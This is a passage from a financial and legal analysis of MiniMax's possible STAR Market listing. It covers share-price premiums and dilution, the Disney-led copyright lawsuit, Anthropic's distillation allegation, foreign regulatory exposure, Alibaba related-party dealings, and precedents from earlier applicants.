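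TMTPost's *从港股千元股到备战科创板，MiniMax暗藏资本“阳谋”* similarly argues that AI shares in Hong Kong rise and fall with expectations for American interest rates, while STAR Market investors pay extra for advanced technology that could replace foreign products.

Stock Connect weakens this argument somewhat. A mainland fund that wants to own MiniMax can already buy it in Hong Kong, so it has less reason to accept a much higher price in Shanghai. But the link would not force the two prices to match, because the Hong Kong and Shanghai shares would not be interchangeable.

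In June, unnamed analysts cited by Taibo put the usual mainland premium at 30% to 40%. The Hang Seng Stock Connect China AH Premium Index tracks the current average, and a reading of 130 means that A-shares cost 30% more than the same companies' Hong Kong shares. Banks and other large, established companies weigh heavily in the index, so it is a poor guide to the share price of a young AI developer.

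The gap can be much wider for individual technology companies. The memory-products company Longsys set its Hong Kong offer price at 36% of the price in an earlier sale of mainland shares, according to a Yicai headline on 7 September. Some of that gap may reflect a change in the market between the two sales.

### Whether MiniMax can count on a premium

A premium is plausible, but MiniMax would be unwise to rely on one. The company receives only the offering price for the new shares. When SMIC's shares roughly tripled on their first day in Shanghai, the gain went to the people who had bought them in the offering.

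Early gains can also disappear quickly. By mid-November several recent mainland listings had fallen more than 40%, and one had dropped by the daily limit on its second day, according to a Yicai headline. Institutions that have just lost money on new shares are likely to bid less for the next ones. They would also see MiniMax's Hong Kong price when they bid, and Zhipu's Shanghai price if it had listed by then.

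The volatility of MiniMax's shares is a bigger problem for planning. They have moved in a single day by almost as much as the 30% premium that supporters hope for, so the Hong Kong price in the week of the sale could matter more than any premium.

### What RMB 15 billion would cost in shares

MiniMax has not said how much it plans to raise. The following illustration assumes it raises RMB 15 billion, the same as Zhipu's target, which was about HK$17.4 billion at the 29 May exchange rate. It uses that rate throughout and excludes offering costs.

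New shares = HK$17.4 billion ÷ price per share

At HK$840, MiniMax would have needed about 20.7 million new shares, or 6.6% of its shares then in issue. At HK$185, the mid-October price, it would have needed about 94 million, or 27%.

The table shows the number of new shares in millions, with their percentage of the existing shares in brackets.

| Hong Kong price | Shanghai price 20% lower | Same price | Shanghai price 30% higher |
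|---|---|---|---|
| HK$840 (29 May) | 25.9 (8.3%) | 20.7 (6.6%) | 15.9 (5.1%) |
| HK$185 (16 October) | 117.6 (33.4%) | 94.1 (26.7%) | 72.3 (20.5%) |
| HK$87.40 (25 November) | 248.9 (70.6%) | 199.1 (56.5%) | 153.1 (43.4%) |
| HK$155 (4 December) | 140.3 (39.8%) | 112.3 (31.8%) | 86.4 (24.5%) |

A 30% premium reduces the number of new shares by 23%, much less than the fall in the share price since May has increased it. Even with that premium, an offering at the November low would have required more new shares than one at the December price with a 20% discount. To keep the new shares at 6.6% of the existing total, Shanghai buyers would now have to pay about HK$750 a share, almost five times the Hong Kong price.

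Issuing shares does not automatically make existing holders poorer, because the company receives cash in return. At the 4 December price MiniMax was worth about HK$54.6 billion. If it raised HK$17.4 billion at a 30% premium and investors valued the cash at its face amount, each share would be worth:

(54.6 + 17.4) billion ÷ (352.5 + 86.4) million = about HK$164

Existing holders would gain about HK$9 a share, at the expense of Shanghai buyers who paid HK$201.50. With a 20% discount, the same calculation gives about HK$146 a share, and existing holders would lose. They would also lose if MiniMax spent the money badly, whatever the offering price.

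Raising RMB 15 billion now looks too ambitious for MiniMax. At HK$155 a share and without a premium, the company would need to issue more Class A shares than its charter still allows after reserving some for the convertible bonds, so shareholders would first have to increase that limit. An offering equal to 10% of the existing shares would raise about RMB 4.7 billion at the same price.

### Was May the right time to start?

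TMTPost made a reasonable case in June that a second listing would let MiniMax raise money in Shanghai when Hong Kong was weak, with pension funds, insurers and technology funds among the likely buyers. Regulators were also opening the STAR Market to AI developers. The later fall in Hong Kong strengthens the argument for a second market, though Shanghai could fall at the same time.

TMTPost also thought the listing would eventually help early investors cash out. This is less convincing, because their existing shares would stay on the Hong Kong market. A successful Shanghai offering could help them only by supporting the Hong Kong share price.

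Critics thought MiniMax was returning to investors too soon. DoNews stressed that the company was seeking a second listing less than five months after its first, having lost almost US$2.7 billion in four years. Although much of that loss was not money spent, the worry about repeated share sales was fair, and the July placing soon strengthened it.

MiniMax could not have sold shares in Shanghai at HK$840, because tutoring alone takes at least three months and the share price had fallen to about HK$300 by the end of August. Starting the process in May committed the company to very little and brought a later sale closer. The board also named no amount to raise, so it avoided Zhipu's problem of a published target that a falling share price had made hard to reach.

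## Disputes and dependencies that reviewers may question

China's registration rules exclude companies if disputes over core technology or other litigation are serious enough to threaten the business. They also exclude companies whose dealings with related parties are clearly unfair or seriously weaken their independence. Lesser problems don't disqualify a company under these rules, but MiniMax has to convince reviewers that its disputes and dependencies are manageable.

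### The Hollywood studios' lawsuit

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a California federal court on 16 September 2025 over Hailuo AI, its image and video generator. They also sued Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi, MiniMax's Shanghai company, and Nanonoble, a Singapore company that collects Hailuo's subscription payments.

In Disney's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), the studios allege that MiniMax copied their films and programmes to train Hailuo, and that the service produces characters such as Darth Vader on request. They argue that even if the court decides that Hailuo's users make the illegal copies, MiniMax is still liable for encouraging and profiting from them.

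MiniMax's advertising is an important part of the case. The company called Hailuo a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". One paid Instagram post showed a request for a video of Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park, followed by the result. The studios also argue that MiniMax could block their characters, since Hailuo already blocks nudity and violence. They sent a warning letter on 27 August 2025, received no substantive reply, and sued 20 days after sending it.

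MiniMax denied the allegations in its listing document that December, according to MLex's *MiniMax rejects Hollywood copyright claims as it pushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The same month, the judge threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed since the filing. The studios replied that formally delivering the papers in China and Singapore could take eight to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*.

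The Shanghai and Singapore companies later asked the court to dismiss the case, calling it "entirely artificial", as Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al* reported in April 2026. They argued that American courts had no power over them, and that the studios had not shown valid copyrights in the characters themselves or a workable theory of infringement.

Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. rejected these arguments on 22 May, a week before MiniMax signed its tutoring agreement. He wrote that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts" of infringement, according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). An application to register the MiniMax trademark in the US was enough to establish jurisdiction at this stage, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney, Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026).

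At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling does not mean that MiniMax broke the law. MiniMax can still dispute the facts and argue fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

A March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement may help MiniMax a little. The image generator Midjourney is relying on it in a similar case. The studios reply that it does not protect companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The decision is less useful to MiniMax because of its advertisements, which Blumenfeld accepted as grounds for a claim two months after the decision. It also would not defeat the claim that MiniMax itself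 made illegal copies.

No settlement or final judgment was known by early December.

### What the lawsuit could cost

American law allows up to US$150,000 for each work that a company infringes wilfully. The studios listed about 500 registered works, from which MiniMax calculated its worst case for these damages:

500 × US$150,000 = US$75 million

If the infringement were not wilful, the maximum would be US$30,000 a work, or US$15 million in total. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, put the possible damages at hundreds of millions of dollars. The studios could seek more than US$75 million, because they described their lists of works as examples and may claim their actual losses and MiniMax's profits instead of damages per work. But at the maximum rate for wilful infringement, damages of US$200 million would require more than 1,300 works.

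MiniMax could afford to pay US$75 million, which is less than it used in an average month in the first half of 2026. A court order restricting Hailuo could do more lasting damage. The studios want to stop MiniMax from offering the service without copyright protections. Filters might satisfy the court, though some users would leave. Retraining the video models would cost much more.

The immediate loss of revenue would still be limited. MiniMax's apps, including Talkie and Xingye, brought in a total of US$42.6 million in the first half. An order might be harder to apply to the video model H3, because MiniMax released its weights in July and developers already have copies.

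MiniMax reported no material contingent liabilities (possible debts that depend on future events) at 30 June, five weeks after the ruling. International accounting rules require companies to disclose such liabilities unless the chance of payment is remote or the amount is immaterial. Reviewers could reasonably ask which exception MiniMax was relying on and what its American lawyers advised.

Reviewers may also ask about the training data. On 29 September, a magistrate judge in the Midjourney case approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to hand over all the images and videos used to train five generations of its models. The studios' lawyers control the cloud storage that will hold them, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

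A similar order would put MiniMax in a difficult position if its data is in mainland China, because Chinese law requires official approval before a company gives a foreign court data stored there. The American court could penalise MiniMax for withholding evidence if approval never came, but handing over the data would let the studios check exactly what it had copied. Reviewers in Shanghai also have reason to examine the data's origins, because the exchange, in its AI guideline, asks developers how they obtain their data.

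### Anthropic's allegation about Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of secretly using Claude to train their own models. Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build competing ones, and the company does not offer Claude in China.

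Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax. It said MiniMax had focused on coding and using software tools. When a new Claude model came out during the campaign, MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic has the server records, so its count of the exchanges deserves some weight. But Anthropic competes with MiniMax, and outsiders cannot check how it connected the accounts to the company. The count also doesn't show how much the exchanges improved MiniMax's models. MiniMax is not known to have replied in detail, and Anthropic is not known to have sued.

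In an April memo, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and promised to explore ways of holding them accountable. The memo itself imposed no penalty on MiniMax.

A stronger response would be to put MiniMax on the Entity List, which would stop companies from supplying it with American technology without a licence. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 and still went public in Hong Kong a year later. The commercial damage to MiniMax could be greater, because it earns more of its revenue abroad and foreign customers might become wary of it.

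The allegation matters in Shanghai mainly because the red-chip option that MiniMax is most likely to use requires self-developed, internationally leading technology. Reviewers could ask for training records, or for the share of training data that came from other companies' models. An explanation in the prospectus might be enough if that share was small, but MiniMax would have trouble showing that it qualified if its main text models depended heavily on Claude.

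### Foreign customers and the rules that affect them

Customers outside mainland China provided 60.8% of MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026. MiniMax's main revenue table doesn't split this revenue by country, so reviewers will probably want to know how much comes from the United States, where the political risk is greatest.

Losing every foreign customer would have made little difference to MiniMax's first-half loss. At the company's average margin, these customers produced about US$12.7 million of gross profit, compared with an adjusted net loss of US$293 million. Losing them would do more damage to MiniMax's growth and to investors' belief that it can eventually make a profit.

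Several sets of rules could affect this business:

- **Chips:** The United States requires licences to export its most advanced AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, even for use elsewhere. MiniMax's Cayman incorporation therefore does not exempt it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to chips that companies use remotely through the cloud. This would be a serious problem for any developer that rents American chips abroad.
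- **American data:** A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts deals that give Chinese companies access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. A hospital or bank in the United States may therefore decide that MiniMax's models are not worth the legal trouble.
- **Chinese models:** Several American states have barred DeepSeek from government devices. Similar bans on MiniMax would cost it little directly, since it sells mostly to individuals, developers and businesses. They could still make private companies more cautious.
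- **AI companions:** Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to have procedures for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. Users can sue over violations. This is a risk for Talkie.
- **Data leaving China:** Chinese rules from March 2024 make it fairly easy to process foreign users' data in the mainland and send it back. The exemption does not apply if a company adds mainland users' personal data or data that the state considers important, so MiniMax needs to keep the two groups' data separate.

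MiniMax can reduce some of these risks. Designing M4 for Huawei's chips makes the company less dependent on American hardware, and its mainland sales are growing faster than its foreign ones. Neither change exempts the company from the rules on American users' data, which apply because MiniMax is Chinese.

### Alibaba as shareholder, supplier and customer

Alibaba held 11.36% of MiniMax in August 2026. It also sells cloud computing to MiniMax, buys access to MiniMax's models and develops competing models called Qwen.

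MiniMax's spending with Alibaba Cloud rose from US$3.1 million in 2023 to US$10.0 million in 2024 and US$75.9 million in 2025. It equalled about 5% of MiniMax's research spending in 2024, 30% in 2025 and about 25% in the first half of 2026. These percentages are a rough measure of dependence, because some of the computing serves customers and does not count as research.

Alibaba is much less important to MiniMax as a customer than as a supplier. Its purchases from MiniMax totaled US$33,284 in 2024 and US$341,244 in 2025. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax paid Alibaba about 150 times as much as it received from Alibaba. To reach the new limit on its purchases for 2026, Alibaba would have to buy about 14 times as much in the second half as in the first. MiniMax expects Alibaba to use its speech models in media products and its text models in software.

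Reviewers may worry that MiniMax could overpay Alibaba, a large shareholder, at the expense of the others. MiniMax promises to compare Alibaba's prices with those of at least two independent suppliers before each new deal, and to repeat the comparison every six months. Its finance staff check spending against the limits every month. The independent directors and the auditors review the dealings once a year.

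Alibaba also had no say in MiniMax's approval of the new limits. Chen Yingjie, the Alibaba executive on MiniMax's board, abstained from the board's vote, and independent shareholders approved the agreements in September with almost no opposition.

Alibaba Cloud charges MiniMax its standard rates, which MiniMax says are comparable with other suppliers' prices. This is reasonable but imperfect protection against unfair prices, because large customers often negotiate discounts. Reviewers should ask what a competitor would charge for a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

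The safeguards do less to reduce MiniMax's dependence on Alibaba. If Alibaba were short of computing power, it might put its own Qwen models ahead of MiniMax. Reviewers could ask how quickly MiniMax could move its work to another supplier and whether it has tested this. CITIC Securities found that the company could apply its internal rules better, which gives reviewers another reason to check that the price comparisons really happen.

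### What happened to earlier applicants

Previous STAR Market applicants faced similar questions, with mixed results.

| Issue | Applicant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patent lawsuits | Ankon, which makes capsule cameras for stomach examinations | Withdrew in November 2019 |
| Patent lawsuit | Bright Power, a chip designer | Hearing postponed in July 2019; listed in October |
| Copyright lawsuit and reliance on foreign sales | Transsion, a phone maker | Listed in September 2019 |
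| Sales to a shareholder's group | Ninebot | Listed in October 2020 |
| Reliance on related parties | Guoke Huanyu, an aerospace electronics company | Refused in September 2019 |
| American sanctions and losses | CloudWalk, a facial-recognition company | Listed in May 2022 |
| Data sources and ethics | Megvii, a facial-recognition company | Passed the listing committee in September 2021; withdrew in November 2024 |

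These cases were selected, so they are not a basis for estimating MiniMax's odds, but they suggest that the same kind of problem can be routine for one company and stop another's listing.

Ankon withdrew because it did not expect to resolve the patent lawsuits over its main product within the time allowed for the review. Bright Power faced a new lawsuit just before its hearing but satisfied the committee a month later. MiniMax's position looks closer to Bright Power's, because the studios are suing over its image and video service, while most of its revenue now comes from selling access to its models. The comparison would be less reassuring if the studios won an order that affected its other models.

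Transsion's listing went ahead even though the company sold almost all its phones outside China and Huawei sued it for copyright infringement shortly before its shares began trading. It therefore seems that a company can usually deal with heavy reliance on foreign customers by explaining the risks, though phones raise fewer questions about data than AI models do.

Ninebot's experience with related parties is more encouraging for MiniMax than Guoke Huanyu's. More than half of Ninebot's 2019 revenue came from Xiaomi, whose affiliates also owned shares in it, and reviewers asked about this repeatedly before approving the listing. Guoke Huanyu failed partly because the committee doubted that it could win business without its related parties, and partly because its first application left out important information. MiniMax gets less than 1% of its revenue from Alibaba, so it can easily show its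 independence as a seller, but it has more to explain about its computing.

Megvii is the most worrying precedent because it resembled MiniMax in several ways. It was a loss-making Cayman AI company with weighted voting rights, and it was on the Entity List. Reviewers questioned it about the sources of its data and the ethics of its technology. It passed the committee but waited more than three years without getting registered. The exact reason is unclear, but American sanctions alone do not convincingly explain it, because CloudWalk was also on the Entity List and did get registered.
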